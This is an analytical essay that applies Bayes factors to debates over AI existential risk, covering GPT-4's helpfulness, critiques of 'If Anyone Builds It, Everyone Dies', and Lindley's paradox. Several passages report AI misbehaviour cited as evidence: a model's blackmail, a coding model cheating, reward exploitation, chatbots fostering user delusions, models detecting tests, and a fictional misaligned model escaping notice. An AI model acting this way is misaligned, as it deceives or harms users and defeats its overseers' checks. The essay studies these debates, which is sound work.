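In the third column, someone who starts at even odds ends with a probability of 48%, 38% or 23% for the worried worldview, depending on a. Turner's reading of the older arguments corresponds to a large a, and the reply about agentic systems corresponds to a small a. Both sides can therefore calculate correctly and still disagree about whether GPT-4's helpfulness is important evidence.

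The lower figure for optimism is reasonable because optimists disagree among themselves too. Some think AI is easy to steer from the start. Others expect early systems to be clumsy and unreliable, and trust engineers to fix them through trial and error. If the first group's view has a weight of 0.6 and gives helpfulness a probability of 0.9, and the second has a weight of 0.4 and gives it 0.4, the average is

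0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70

At a = 0.1, the worried worldview now has the higher marginal likelihood, 0.83 against 0.70, so GPT-4's helpfulness slightly favours it. The evidence favours the worried worldview whenever a is below about 0.29. Someone who expected AI to seem fine until it became dangerous predicted GPT-4's helpfulness better than an optimist who expected years of visible bugs.

The 0.2 probability of helpfulness under early failure is also a judgement. Turner allowed that the older arguments did not make an unhelpful GPT-4 certain, and a milder reading of them might put the probability of helpfulness at 0.5. If *a* is 0.5 and the probability of helpfulness under optimism is 0.9, this change lowers the Bayes factor from 1.64 to 1.29.

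### A check using the opposite result

People can estimate their own a by asking what they would have concluded if GPT-4 had turned out badly. Turner argued similarly that if a GPT-4 that nobody could get to follow instructions would have been evidence that human values are fragile, then the GPT-4 that OpenAI actually released must be evidence against this.

If a helpful GPT-4 had a probability of 0.9 under the optimistic worldview, an unhelpful one had a probability of 0.1 under that worldview and 0.1 + 0.7a under the worried one. An unhelpful GPT-4 would have favoured the worried worldview by a factor of 1.7 if a is 0.1, 4.5 if it is 0.5, and 7.3 if it is 0.9. Someone who says this failure would have made their worry several times more credible is assuming an a of around one half, so they have to accept that the success counts against their view by a factor of about 1.6. They can consistently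 dismiss the success only if a is small, in which case the failure would also have been weak evidence.

This avoids having to interpret old essays, but it requires people to say honestly how they would have reacted if GPT-4 had not been helpful. They may find that hard to imagine now that they know it was.

### How the worldview changes inside

Suppose that a really was 0.5 before GPT-4. The worried worldview loses some probability to optimism, by the factor of 1.64, but its own weights change more. The weight on early failure becomes

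0.5 × 0.2 / 0.55 ≈ 0.18

and the weight on late failure rises to 0.82. A second, similar assistant that also behaves well now has a probability of 0.77 under the worried worldview, so it adds a factor of only 1.16. A third adds 1.04. With these weights the cap on the combined factor is 1 / (1 − a), or 2.

The part of the worldview that predicted early trouble has lost most of its probability, and the people who still hold the worldview mostly believe the other part. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. It can still look like evasion to an opponent, because the worried side seems to care less about each new success and its remaining arguments are about systems that do not exist yet.

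The change also makes a different kind of test more powerful. Suppose late failure assigns good behaviour by a highly agentic, situationally aware system a probability of only 0.3, while early failure still assigns it 0.2 and optimism 0.9. With the new weights, the worried worldview's average is 0.28, so such behaviour would favour optimism by a factor of about 3.2. But if a dangerous system would behave well whenever anyone was watching, the 0.3 should be closer to 0.9, and the factor drops back to about 1.16. Habryka thought that AI systems and the institutions around them do mask problems. How strongly good behaviour by future agents favours optimism therefore depends heavily on whether researchers can tell good aims from concealed bad ones.

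A shift from early to late failure can even cancel the reassurance. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 30% if failures show early, because people see them and respond, 70% if they show late, and 2% under the optimistic worldview. Someone at even odds between the worldviews, with a at 0.5, starts with a total risk of

0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 2% = 26%

After GPT-4, the worried worldview's probability is 38%, but the risk if it is right has risen from 50% to 63%. The total risk is about 25%. This person now thinks the worried worldview is a good deal less likely, but expects almost as much danger as before.

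That assumption is not far-fetched. One participant in the dispute suggested that it might have been better if feedback training had failed obviously early on, because AI companies would then have had to develop methods that keep working in more powerful systems. Someone who thinks early failures would be impossible to fix should reverse the two risks, and would then find GPT-4 reassuring on both counts.

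### Choosing the weights after the result

When someone's weight on early failure shifts from 0.5 to 0.18, their odds on the worried worldview fall by a factor of 1.64. If someone instead decides afterwards that their weight had always been 0.1, their odds fall by a factor of only 1.08. Starting from even odds, the first person ends at 38% on the worried worldview and the second at 48%. The ten-point difference comes entirely from changing the starting weight.

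Both people now say that failures will appear late, and they make similar predictions about the next assistant, so an outsider cannot tell from their present views alone which of them updated honestly. This is one reason the dispute turned into an argument about what people wrote years earlier. Barnett says that MIRI's present arguments matter far more than any mistakes it made a decade ago. He is right about predicting future systems, but the old weights determine how much credence the worldview should have lost.

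Memory is a poor guide to earlier views. One reviewer of the essay suggested that people find it hard to notice how their own views have changed, and that someone who read Yudkowsky's early essays in 2024 knows better what they said than someone who read them in 2008. Several contributors to the LessWrong thread felt that others were rewriting history, but they may have been misremembering too. The two groups had also often read different writers.

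The last possibility can mislead outsiders even when everyone is honest. Suppose that half of the worried camp had an a of 0.9 and the other half had 0.1. The camp as a whole gives helpfulness a probability of 0.55, as if its a were 0.5. After GPT-4, the share of credence that belongs to the second half rises to

0.83 / (0.27 + 0.83) ≈ 75%

If the first half also goes quiet or changes its mind, most of the worried people still talking can truthfully say they expected this all along. A listener who thinks they represent the whole original camp will calculate 1.08 when the right figure is 1.64. One commenter in the thread anticipated this kind of claim, in which people say a particular researcher thought the problem was important but their own group never agreed. The commenter asked whether the group had ever mentioned the disagreement at the time.

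Revising a starting weight is sometimes legitimate. Someone might realise that they overlooked a good argument, such as that a system able to understand a request is unlikely to misread it as crudely as the genie did. If that argument would have persuaded them in 2015, their 2015 weights were mistaken and they can recalculate with better ones. But a good argument for late failure looks better once early failure has not happened. Anyone who revises in this way should at least say so, and should consider whether they would have accepted an equally good argument against their worldview.

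### Whether a worldview has a likelihood at all

Likelihoodists, who include the statistician Richard Royall and the philosopher Elliott Sober, would object to the table regardless of the numbers in it. They accept the ratio of two likelihoods as a measure of evidence but avoid prior probabilities that have no objective basis. The weights inside a composite hypothesis are prior probabilities. On their view, if those weights have no objective basis, the hypothesis has no likelihood and the ratio can't be calculated.

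Sober's example is the 1919 eclipse expedition, which measured how much the Sun bends starlight. Einstein's general relativity and Newton's theory each predict a definite amount, so the measurements could be used to compare them, and they favoured general relativity. The claim that general relativity is false gives the measurements no definite probability, because it covers countless other theories, including ones nobody has invented.

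A likelihoodist could still compare the sub-hypotheses. GPT-4's helpfulness favours easy steering over early failure by a factor of 4.5 (0.9 / 0.2) and does not distinguish easy steering from late failure. People on both sides of the 2023 dispute could accept these statements. But someone deciding how worried to be still has to assign weights to early and late failure.

Robust Bayesians, such as the statistician James Berger, keep the weights but calculate the answer for every set they consider reasonable and report the range. If a could be anything from 0.1 to 0.5, and the optimists' probability anything from 0.70 to 0.90, the factor for optimism lies between 0.84 and 1.64. Someone who started at even odds could end anywhere from 54% to 38% on the worried worldview. The range of factors includes 1, so on these assumptions the evidence could favor either worldview, and anyone who claims it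 favors one in particular needs an argument for narrower ranges.

The range depends on the judgement about which weights are reasonable. Allowing every possible weight widens it to 0.44 to 4.5, the lowest and highest Bayes factors between any optimistic sub-hypothesis and any worried one. That is too wide to be very informative, but it rules out the claim that GPT-4's behaviour refuted either side.

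The psychologist Wolf Vanpaemel argued in *Prior sensitivity in theory testing* (2010) that a Bayes factor should depend on the prior when the prior expresses the theory's claims, just as it depends on the theory's equations. He was answering critics, who often complain that Bayes factors depend on the prior, including the width of a continuous prior over possible effect sizes. On his view, a worried worldview that gives early failure a weight of 0.9 is a different theory from one that gives it 0.1. GPT-4's helpfulness is evidence against the first and nearly neutral for the second.

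This fits the 2023 dispute well, since much of that dispute was about which of those theories MIRI had held. It also sensibly requires anyone who wants credit for a worldview's predictions to state its weights before the observation, as they would any other part of the theory. It is too late to do this for past disputes, where a range is probably the best anyone can give.

### Probabilities as a basis for policy

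The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) make a broader objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that if a government restricts people's freedom because of a probability, it should be able to justify that probability to them. They think nobody can do this for the risk of human extinction from AI.

Insurers can justify their estimates of car accident risk with records of similar drivers, but no past events resemble extinction by AI closely enough to support an estimate. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency changes with size. There is no comparable theory for AI. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the results "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament,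 the top of the AI experts' middle range of estimates was at least 100 times the bottom of the superforecasters' middle range.

A good record on other questions would not tell us whom to trust, because forecasters can greatly exaggerate small risks with almost no effect on their scores. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one event in a hundred. The expected difference in their logarithmic scores is about 0.01 on those events, or about 0.0001 averaged over all events. Individual scores have a variance of about 0.1, so the standard error of an average of N scores is the square root of 0.1 / N. Making this much smaller than 0.0001 takes on the order of a hundred million forecasts.

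The objection applies fully to the weight on early failure, which nobody can check against a long series of similar cases. It applies less to the likelihoods. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones because people can build a track record on them, and the probability of a helpful assistant under a definite sub-hypothesis is closer to a milestone forecast than to an estimate of extinction. The starting odds are a bigger problem than the weights or the likelihoods. Across the whole table, the choice of weights changes the Bayes factor about fourfold, whereas the forecasters' estimates of extinction differed by a factor of 100 or more.

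Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments treating a 10% estimate as a finding. They do not object to such estimates as an academic exercise or for private decisions, and their argument allows people to use invented numbers to check whether their own claims are consistent. They prefer policies that would help across a wide range of risk levels, including negligible risk, and they reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to make the danger worse.

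One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is also hard to be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would increase it. The reader added that a policy that works well when the risk is negligible should also work well when it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict others. That gives governments a reason to hesitate before restricting AI, but the prediction that restrictions would raise the risk still needs its own evidence.

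## Predicting the outcome but not the path to it

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI far more capable than people will kill everyone on Earth if developers train it with anything like present methods. They do not claim to know what such an AI would want or what it would do first. Critics object that if a theory predicts the outcome but not the steps leading to it, nobody can test it until it is too late. The objection is partly right, but a forecaster can be vague about the path in two ways, which have different drawbacks. One is to spread probability thinly over many possible paths, and the other is to make no forecast of the path at all.

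### Many possible goals, one ending

An outcome can be easier to predict than the steps that lead to it. A beginner who plays chess against a world champion cannot predict the champion's moves but can be nearly certain of losing.

Yudkowsky and Soares think they can predict the outcome of building superhuman AI but not the path to it. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes their central claim, that a mature AI's preferences will be "complicated, practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution. It would have been hard to predict that natural selection would give people a taste for ice cream or peacocks their enormous tails, and they expect training to give AI preferences just as strange. They think an AI more powerful than humanity would then kill everyone as a side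 effect of pursuing those preferences.

An outcome can be predictable even when the path to it is not. Suppose that training could leave a superhuman AI with any of 1,000 goals, all equally likely, and that 990 of them would lead it to kill everyone. Each goal has a probability of only 0.1%, so nobody can predict which one the AI will have, but the probability that it kills everyone is 99%.

The result in this example depends on weighting all the goals equally. If developers could put half the weight on the ten safe goals, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 50%, even though 99% of the possible goals would still be lethal. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that any training could do this, while Barnett and his co-authors think ordinary training largely does it already. Counting the possible goals cannot settle this disagreement.

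The book also argues that experience will not help enough. Before AI becomes superhuman, engineers can test ideas on systems too weak to kill everyone. Afterwards the ideas have to work on the first try, because a superhuman AI that tried to kill everyone would succeed.

### The case against the book

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, which makes simulated tasks and tests that AI developers use to train their models. Their essay opens by noting that critics say this work will destroy the world, and the three have an obvious stake in whether those critics are right. Barnett also wrote the 2023 essay on GPT-4's helpfulness.

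Yudkowsky and Soares base their forecast on a theory of how training shapes an AI's motives. Developers have already trained many AIs, and Barnett and colleagues argue that the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it has no testable consequences for any of them. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for an example of an unfriendly superintelligence. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or how easily developers would make them friendly. Yudkowsky and Soares have nevertheless always maintained that their theories were compatible with the new evidence, a practice Barnett and colleagues consider closer to theology than to science.

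Yudkowsky and Soares write that a chatbot's friendly talk reveals little about its motives, because its developers trained it until it talked that way. In their view, many goals could produce the same talk, and most of them would be disastrous in a much more powerful system. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same of a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The coworker could be trying to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

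The cookie example works because people know from long experience with colleagues that poisoners are rare. Nobody has comparable experience with superhuman AI. Still, the example exposes a weakness in the argument from "most possible goals". Most possible reasons for sharing food might be sinister too, but we can't infer from this how common sinister reasons are.

Barnett and colleagues also make two complaints that cannot both apply to the same version of the theory. They say it makes no testable predictions about early systems, but also that it would most naturally predict AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that in late 2025 people rarely if ever caught one doing so. If the theory does predict plotting, it is testable and has done badly.

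S.K., a LessWrong user who answered the essay passage by passage, rejects that prediction. S.K. argues that no existing model could survive without people or take over the world, so a model would gain nothing by trying, and adds that leading models probably detect when people are testing them. On this version of the theory, we should expect to see no plots, so their absence counts very little against the book.

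### The misbehaviour the book cites

Yudkowsky and Soares do sometimes cite current AI systems as evidence for their view. In an online appendix they list six kinds of misbehaviour, including blackmail by a model from the AI company Anthropic, cheating by a coding model that did so regularly, and chatbots driving users into delusion. They say the list fits their theory of "alien drives" and contradicts the theory that it is easy to make AIs nice.

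They can consistently treat friendliness as weak evidence and misbehaviour as strong evidence, since developers train for the first and try to prevent the second. But anyone who counts a list like theirs as evidence for alien drives must accept that a clean record in early systems would have been evidence against alien drives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a list had a probability of 0.9 if AIs have alien drives and 0.4 if niceness is easy. The list then favours alien drives by a factor of 2.25. A clean record would have had probabilities of 0.1 and 0.6, and would have favoured easy niceness by a factor of 6.

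Barnett and colleagues offer a third explanation, "human drives". They point out that blackmail, flattery and antisemitism are all human failings, so the list fits human drives better than alien ones. S.K. disputes this, citing GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that developed an obsession with spirals and got users to post about it online. If human drives also gave the list a probability of 0.9, the list would be evidence against easy niceness but would not distinguish human drives from alien ones.

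It is also unclear how much that distinction matters for the risk. S.K. remarks that if AIs did have human drives, aligning them might be no easier than it would have been to stop Germans from endorsing Nazism. In the replies to Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader called alien preferences a red herring, because a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too, and wanted critics to answer the best case for catastrophe, not only the book's. Another replied that a case without alien preferences is no longer Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Both can be right, because evidence of human-like drives would make the book's theory much less probable but would lower the probability of the wider worried worldview by less, since some of its sub-hypotheses do not need AI to be alien.

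Another reply is that specialists already expected AIs to exploit badly designed rewards by the time MIRI's researchers warned of it. Researchers had seen this behaviour before MIRI existed. In a 1998 paper, experimenters rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. Similar behaviour in modern systems is therefore evidence against the view that AI would do as intended, but it gives a Bayes factor of about 1 between MIRI's theory and ordinary expert opinion.

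### A sharp forecast against an even spread

Turner and Habryka had argued about the same problem in the 2023 LessWrong discussion *How do you feel about LessWrong these days*. When Habryka said he expected AI to look great until it "explodes", Turner answered that a hypothesis that "smears probability" over a wide range of outcomes loses to one that predicts events more sharply. Habryka replied that his model would probably make the same short-term predictions as Turner's, so both would get "equal Bayes points".

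Take ten possible outcomes for the next AI system. A sharp theory gives one of them a probability of 0.5 and divides the rest equally, so each of the other nine gets about 0.056. A second theory spreads its probability evenly and gives each outcome 0.1. The Bayes factors are

favoured outcome occurs: 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 for the sharp theory

another outcome occurs: 0.1 / 0.056 = 1.8 for the even spread

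Turner is right that the spread has a cost, but only when the sharp theory is good enough. Let f be the long-run share of questions on which the favoured outcome occurs. In bits, the sharp theory gains 2.32 for each success and loses 0.85 for each failure, so it comes out ahead if

2.32f > 0.85(1 − f), which gives f > 0.27

A theorist who favours one outcome in this way can therefore be wrong on seven questions out of ten and still do better than someone who spread their probability evenly, but will do worse if wrong on eight.

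As another participant in the discussion noticed, Habryka's own forecast that "AI will look great" was a fairly sharp prediction, not an even spread of probability. Turner's criticism applies better to Yudkowsky's remark to Christiano that neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap in OpenAI's Codex would give him good reason to be very surprised.

### The Occam factor

The physicist David MacKay explained why spreading probability counts against a theory using a quantity called the Occam factor, named after the principle of preferring simpler explanations. A flexible theory can usually fit whatever happens, because some version of it would have predicted the result. The Occam factor reduces the credit the theory gets for that fit, because the theory also spread its probability over all its other versions.

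The discrete form follows from Bayes's rule. Let w be a sub-hypothesis's weight before an observation E, and w′ its weight afterwards. The rule gives w′ = w × P(E | h) / P(E | W), and rearranging it gives

P(E | W) = P(E | h) × (w / w′)

The theory's marginal likelihood is the likelihood of a sub-hypothesis h multiplied by w / w′, the ratio of h's prior weight within the theory to its posterior weight. If h is the sub-hypothesis that fits best, this ratio is the Occam factor. It is small when the observation moves a lot of the theory's weight onto h. MacKay usually applied the idea to theories with continuous parameters, where the width of the prior has the same effect.

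For example, the even spread could consist of ten sub-hypotheses with weights of 0.1, each of which assigns probability 1 to a different outcome. Whichever outcome occurs, one sub-hypothesis predicted it perfectly, and its weight rises from 0.1 to 1. The Occam factor is 0.1, so the theory as a whole has a likelihood of 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. Someone who looked only at the successful sub-hypothesis would think the theory had predicted the result.

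In the earlier example with three paces of progress, both worldviews had the same best sub-hypothesis, fast progress, with a likelihood of 0.60. Its weight rose from 0.30 to 0.62 in the worried worldview and from 0.15 to 0.45 in the unworried one. Dividing the old weight by the new one gives Occam factors of 0.48 and 0.33, and their ratio is the Bayes factor of 1.45. When two flexible worldviews share a sub-hypothesis that fits well, the Bayes factor between them reflects only the difference in their penalties for flexibility.

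The factor also depends on which observation is used, and this helps the book's argument. With 1,000 equally likely goals, a quirk that only one goal would produce gets a likelihood of at most 0.001. But 990 of the goals would lead to the catastrophe, so it gets a likelihood of 0.99. Uncertainty about an AI's goals therefore greatly lowers Yudkowsky and Soares's score on its particular quirks but barely lowers their score on the catastrophe.

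### Borrowing the common forecast

If people derive no forecast of early AI systems from their theory, they still need one, and the natural choice is the forecast that well-informed people in general would make. Their Bayes factor against anyone else who uses that forecast is then exactly 1, whatever happens. They avoid the penalty for spreading probability over many outcomes because they have spread it no further than the common forecast does.

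Even if they borrow the common forecast, they can still lose ground to a rival who forecasts better. If the common forecast were the even spread and never changed, Turner's sharp theory would gain a factor of 5 with every success. But a sensible common forecast would be updated after each success. If it began as an equal mixture of the sharp theory and the even spread, it would give the next favoured outcome a probability of 0.30 at the start, 0.43 after one success and 0.48 after two.

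| Successes in a row | Sharp theory against a fixed even spread | Sharp theory against a common forecast that learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 25 | 1.92 |
| 3 | 125 | 1.98 |
| No limit | No limit | 2 |

The last column never exceeds 2, which is 1 divided by the sharp theory's initial weight in the common forecast. If that weight had been 0.1, the limit would have been 10. So Turner's argument is strong against people who keep making vague forecasts after a better theory has appeared, and much weaker against people who adopt that theory's forecasts as it succeeds. It is weaker only if they adopt each forecast before seeing the result, not if they say afterwards that their view was compatible with it.

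A worried person can accept Turner's account of present AI systems and still think that it will stop holding at some higher level of capability. Turner's successful predictions therefore favour the unworried worldview only to the extent that his account started with more weight in that worldview than in the worried one. If it started with a weight of 0.6 in the unworried worldview and 0.3 in the worried one, no number of successful predictions could favour the unworried worldview by more than a factor of 2.

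A third participant in the discussion thought that even this gave early systems too much importance. If someone with a good theory of the board game Go dabbles in chess and misjudges a move, the mistake does not discredit the Go theory. Classical worries about alignment concern the world after artificial general intelligence, this participant argued, so forecasts about earlier systems should not count for or against them. That means correct forecasts should earn no credit either. Few people who claim that events have vindicated them would accept this. On the participant's view, if the original arguments look weak, only events after artificial general intelligence could strengthen them.

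### Whether the theory can stay silent

Turner's best reply was that people who expect catastrophe often can't reasonably decline to predict the path to it. Many of their reasons for expecting it involve claims about how training works, and those claims should already have visible effects. He gave several examples besides GPT-4's helpfulness.

One was Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges possible training examples against written principles. Turner thought that anyone who believed an AI would find it very hard to reason about its own future behaviour should have expected the method to work poorly, yet it worked quite well. Another was the idea that intelligence is a package deal, so that nobody could remove the dangerous parts of a capable AI and keep the rest. Researchers had made a model less sycophantic by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, with little apparent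 loss of ability. Turner said he had predicted such results in person and that Habryka had expected the opposite.

He also described a network that he and his colleagues had trained to solve mazes and then studied. They found several redundant representations of the goal in it, whereas one theory of how dangerous goals arise holds that training tends to produce a single simple one.

These results vary in strength. We may learn little about a general AI's motives from a small maze-solver, and a method that works on a chatbot can fail on a smarter system. But the disagreement over the model's internal activity is the sort of evidence that Habryka's "equal Bayes points" leaves out, because by Turner's account the two men made different short-term predictions. Habryka had said that he expected to disagree with Turner in many domains and would be happy to bet on those.

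### What remains when early evidence does not count

A theory that makes no predictions about early systems can't gain support from their behavior. If every release has a Bayes factor of 1, a person who starts at 10% on the book's theory will still be at 10% after a hundred releases. To reach 90%, they would need a combined factor of 81, or 6.3 bits, entirely from arguments that do not depend on how early systems behave.

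In the forum replies to Barnett and colleagues, one defender accepted this and saw nothing wrong with it. The defender thought many arguments about AI risk have to be logical, because there are good reasons to expect the relevant behaviour to be absent or easy to correct until systems are very capable. If the danger follows logically, the defender argued, it is silly to object that there is no empirical evidence. This is a fair reply to anyone who accepts only experiments, but a logical argument can't make its conclusion more certain than its premises, and the main premises here are about what training does to a network.

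The comparison with evolution matters most. Barnett and colleagues object that natural selection can alter only the genome, which contains very little of what a brain ends up knowing. Training adjusts every connection in a network directly, so they think it resembles learning within one lifetime. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest, for example, will very probably learn to condemn it too.

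The same defender answered that developers can adjust all those connections only through a simple measure of error and a standard rule for reducing it. Both would easily fit in a genome, and developers choose them largely by intuition. This is a good point about the training rule, but it leaves out the training data, which contain far more detail about human behaviour than any genome could. The analogy was supposed to show whether an AI learns to share the values in those data or only to reproduce the behaviour. I do not think either side's comparison settles this, and the analogy seems a weak basis for a probability above 90% or below 1%.

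### Evidence that arrives too late

A commenter who defended Barnett's use of the word "unfalsifiable" argued that a claim can be falsifiable when its negation is not. If Jesus returned tomorrow, that would refute the claim that he will never return, but an ordinary day would not refute the claim that he will return someday. Similarly, a catastrophe would refute the claim that AI is safe, while an ordinary year does not refute the claim that AI will eventually kill everyone. The decisive evidence for the worried side would be the catastrophe itself, which would leave nobody alive to use it.

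A defender of MIRI objected that a theory is unfalsifiable only relative to a rival that makes the same predictions. On this view, each day that passes without Jesus returning is slight evidence against the claim that he will.

By the same reasoning, years without a catastrophe count against the worried worldview, though at first very little. Habryka said he had never put much probability on being dead by 2023, and that being alive in 20 or 30 years would count against his view. Suppose the worried worldview implies an 80% chance of catastrophe within 25 years, the unworried one implies practically none, and someone starts with 50% credence in each. Survival for 25 years has a probability of 0.2 under the first and about 1 under the second, so it favours the unworried worldview by a factor of about 5 and lowers the person's credence in the worried one to about 17%.

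The possible changes still average out to zero, because a catastrophe, which has a 40% chance, would raise the credence to 100%. But anyone who survives to check the record will see only the fall. If ordinary survival and catastrophe were the only two possible observations, a theory that predicts catastrophe could never gain a good track record, even if it were true. One proponent in the 2023 discussion admitted that the lack of early predictions was "an issue", but described demands for immediate bets as challenges "that you're set up to lose if you take them on".

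The asymmetry is less severe if there are warnings short of catastrophe. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to pass through a long middle stage in which it can resist control in some circumstances but not others. They compare AI at that stage to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world. People would then see problems and correct them, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. If Barnett and colleagues are right about the middle stage, Yudkowsky and Soares ought to be able to predict how AIs will behave in it, and their theory could gain or lose a lot of support before anything irreversible happened.

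Yudkowsky and Soares compare slow progress to raising unfriendly dragons, which would roast their keepers as adults no matter how slowly they grew. S.K. makes the same point with *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which a company improves its AI step by step. One of the intermediate models is already misaligned, but nobody notices because researchers cannot read its reasoning. So a gradual path would provide useful tests only if people could recognise a misaligned system.

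Some defenders also find the charge of unfalsifiability unfair because MIRI said that powerful AI was coming and would kill everyone when most people believed neither. They object that many people now accept the first claim but call the second untestable. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gave powerful AI a 30% chance of arriving, and catastrophe a 50% chance if it did. News that raises the 30% to 90% triples the probability that it comes and kills everyone, from 15% to 45%, but also triples the probability that it comes and does not kill everyone. MIRI's view therefore gains a lot of credibility relative to the view that powerful AI would never come, but none relative to the view that it would come safely.

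Bets have the same problem. In the 2026 replies on the Effective Altruism Forum, a sceptic offered to bet up to $10,000 against short AI timelines. A reader who expected drastic change by around 2035 pointed out that winning an ordinary bet would be worthless to them, since money would be useless by then. They suggested that the sceptic instead pay them $1,000 immediately and get back $2,000, adjusted for investment returns, in 2035. Leaving aside the risk of default, this bet favours the sceptic if the world has a better than even chance of still being ordinary by then. But the reader expected money to lose its value whether AI killed everyone or brought limitless abundance. Both outcomes would settle the bet the same way, so it could test when AI will transform the world but not whether people will survive.

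## Lindley's paradox

Data can support a sharp theory over one that spreads its probability across many outcomes, even when the sharp theory has predicted badly. Lindley's paradox, named after the statistician Dennis Lindley, is an extreme case. A result can be so improbable under a sharp hypothesis that a standard test rejects the hypothesis, while the Bayes factor from the same result favours it over a diffuse rival. Statisticians have argued about this since the 1950s.

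Lindley's paradox is useful in arguments about AI because it separates how surprising a result is from how well it distinguishes two hypotheses. In the paradox, a result can reject a precise hypothesis in a significance test and still favor it over a diffuse alternative. This reversal rarely carries over to comparisons of AI risk worldviews, because both worldviews are usually diffuse.

### Two verdicts on one result

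Suppose someone measures a quantity n times, and the measurements follow a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and known variance σ². The point hypothesis, H₀, is that θ equals a particular value, θ₀. The alternative, H₁, is that θ has some other value. H₁ is composite, with one sub-hypothesis for each of these other values. Instead of a list of weights, it has a continuous prior distribution over them, here a normal distribution with mean θ₀ and variance τ².

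A significance test looks only at H₀. It takes the average of the measurements, x̄, and finds how far this lies from θ₀ in standard errors. One standard error is σ/√n, the typical error of an average of n measurements, so the distance is

z = √n (x̄ − θ₀) / σ

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from θ₀, in either direction, if H₀ is true. At z = 1.96 the p-value is 5%, so by the usual convention the test rejects H₀.

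The Bayes factor also needs the probability of the result under H₁. If H₀ is true, x̄ varies around θ₀ with variance σ²/n. If H₁ is true, it varies around θ₀ with variance σ²/n + τ², because θ itself could be anywhere in the prior. Let r be the number of observations times the prior variance divided by the data variance:

r = nτ² / σ²

The variance of x̄ under H₁ is then 1 + r times its variance under H₀, and dividing one normal density by the other gives

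BF₀₁ = √(1 + r) × exp(−(z²/2) × r / (1 + r))

BF₀₁ is the Bayes factor for H₀ against H₁, so values above 1 favour the point hypothesis. At z = 1.96 the formula gives:

| r | BF₀₁ | Probability of H₀, starting from even odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.54 | 35% |
| 100 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 14.7 | 94% |

The p-value is 5% in every row. As r grows, the exponential approaches exp(−z²/2), about 0.15, while the square root keeps growing, so the Bayes factor passes 1 when r is about 42.

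Lindley described a researcher who is 95% confident that θ differs from θ₀ and also 95% sure that it does not. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (Robert, 2013) gives 16,818 as the sample size at which this happens if τ equals σ and the prior odds are even. If H₀ is initially ten times as likely as H₁, 164 observations are enough.

The Bayes factor for the null is lowest when 1 + r equals z², and at z = 1.96 this minimum is 0.47. A result that just reaches the 5% threshold therefore favours a normal alternative of this kind by a factor of at most 2.1, or about one bit, whatever the value of r.

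### Sample size and prior width

*The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (Cousins, 2014) recounts that Harold Jeffreys noticed the conflict in 1939. He saw that a fixed cutoff for the Bayes factor does not correspond to a fixed z, and that the gap grows with the number of observations, but he thought it would seldom matter in practice. In 1957 Lindley stressed that the gap has no limit. For any fixed p-value, however small, a large enough sample makes the Bayes factor favour H₀ by as much as one likes.

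In a reply the same year, Maurice Bartlett pointed out that Lindley had made θ equally likely anywhere in an interval but had left the interval's length out of his formula. With the length included, the Bayes factor also depends on the width of the prior, which Bartlett thought made the answer much more arbitrary. In the formula above, n and τ² appear only as a product, so for a given z, making the prior ten times as wide has the same effect on the Bayes factor as collecting a hundred times as many observations.

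*Bayesian hypothesis tests with diffuse priors* (Ormerod, Stewart and colleagues, 2017) treats the two as separate problems. Its data from a 1987 psychokinesis experiment show how much the width of the prior matters. A subject tried to influence a random event generator that should succeed half the time by chance. It succeeded in 52,263,470 of 104,490,000 trials, or 50.018%. The p-value is about 0.0003. Yet if the alternative makes every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, the Bayes factor is about 12 in favour of pure chance. With a standard prior that puts more weight near 0 and 100%, it is about 19.

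Few people who believe in psychokinesis expect a subject to succeed 90% of the time. Suppose their hypothesis is that the rate lies between 49.9% and 50.1%. The prior is then 500 times as dense around the observed rate, and the same trials favour an effect by a factor of about 42, though they favour a slightly biased machine just as much. The Bayes factor differs only because this alternative allows a narrower range of effects.

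### The sub-hypotheses that fit badly

The p-value and the Bayes factor conflict when the Bayes factor averages over all values of θ instead of using the best-fitting one. Cousins compares H₀ with the single best-fitting value, using only the observed result, and gets a likelihood ratio of exp(−z²/2). At z = 1.96, that value fits 6.8 times better than θ₀ however large the sample, so this ratio is evidence against H₀, in line with the p-value. The paradox therefore cannot arise only because every p-value here includes results more extreme than the one observed, a practice Jeffreys mocked for rejecting hypotheses over results "that have not occurred".

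Demortier and Lyons (2014), in *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics*, write the average in a form that makes the cause visible. For each value of θ, let λ(θ) be the likelihood of the data under θ₀ divided by their likelihood under θ. Each λ(θ) is an ordinary Bayes factor between two simple hypotheses. Let π(θ) be the prior density under H₁. Then

BF₀₁ = 1 / ∫ [1 / λ(θ)] π(θ) dθ

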